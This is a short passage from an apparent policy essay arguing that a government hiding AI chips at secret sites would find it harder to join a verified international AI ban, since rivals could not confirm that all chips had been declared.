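Concealment is also hard to combine with a treaty. Once a government has scattered chips among secret sites, its rivals can't be sure it has declared them all. Inspectors could still count the chips in a bunker or behind an air defense battery if the owner let them in. A country that followed Mazarr's advice to hide part of its AI infrastructure would therefore find it harder to join a verified ban later.
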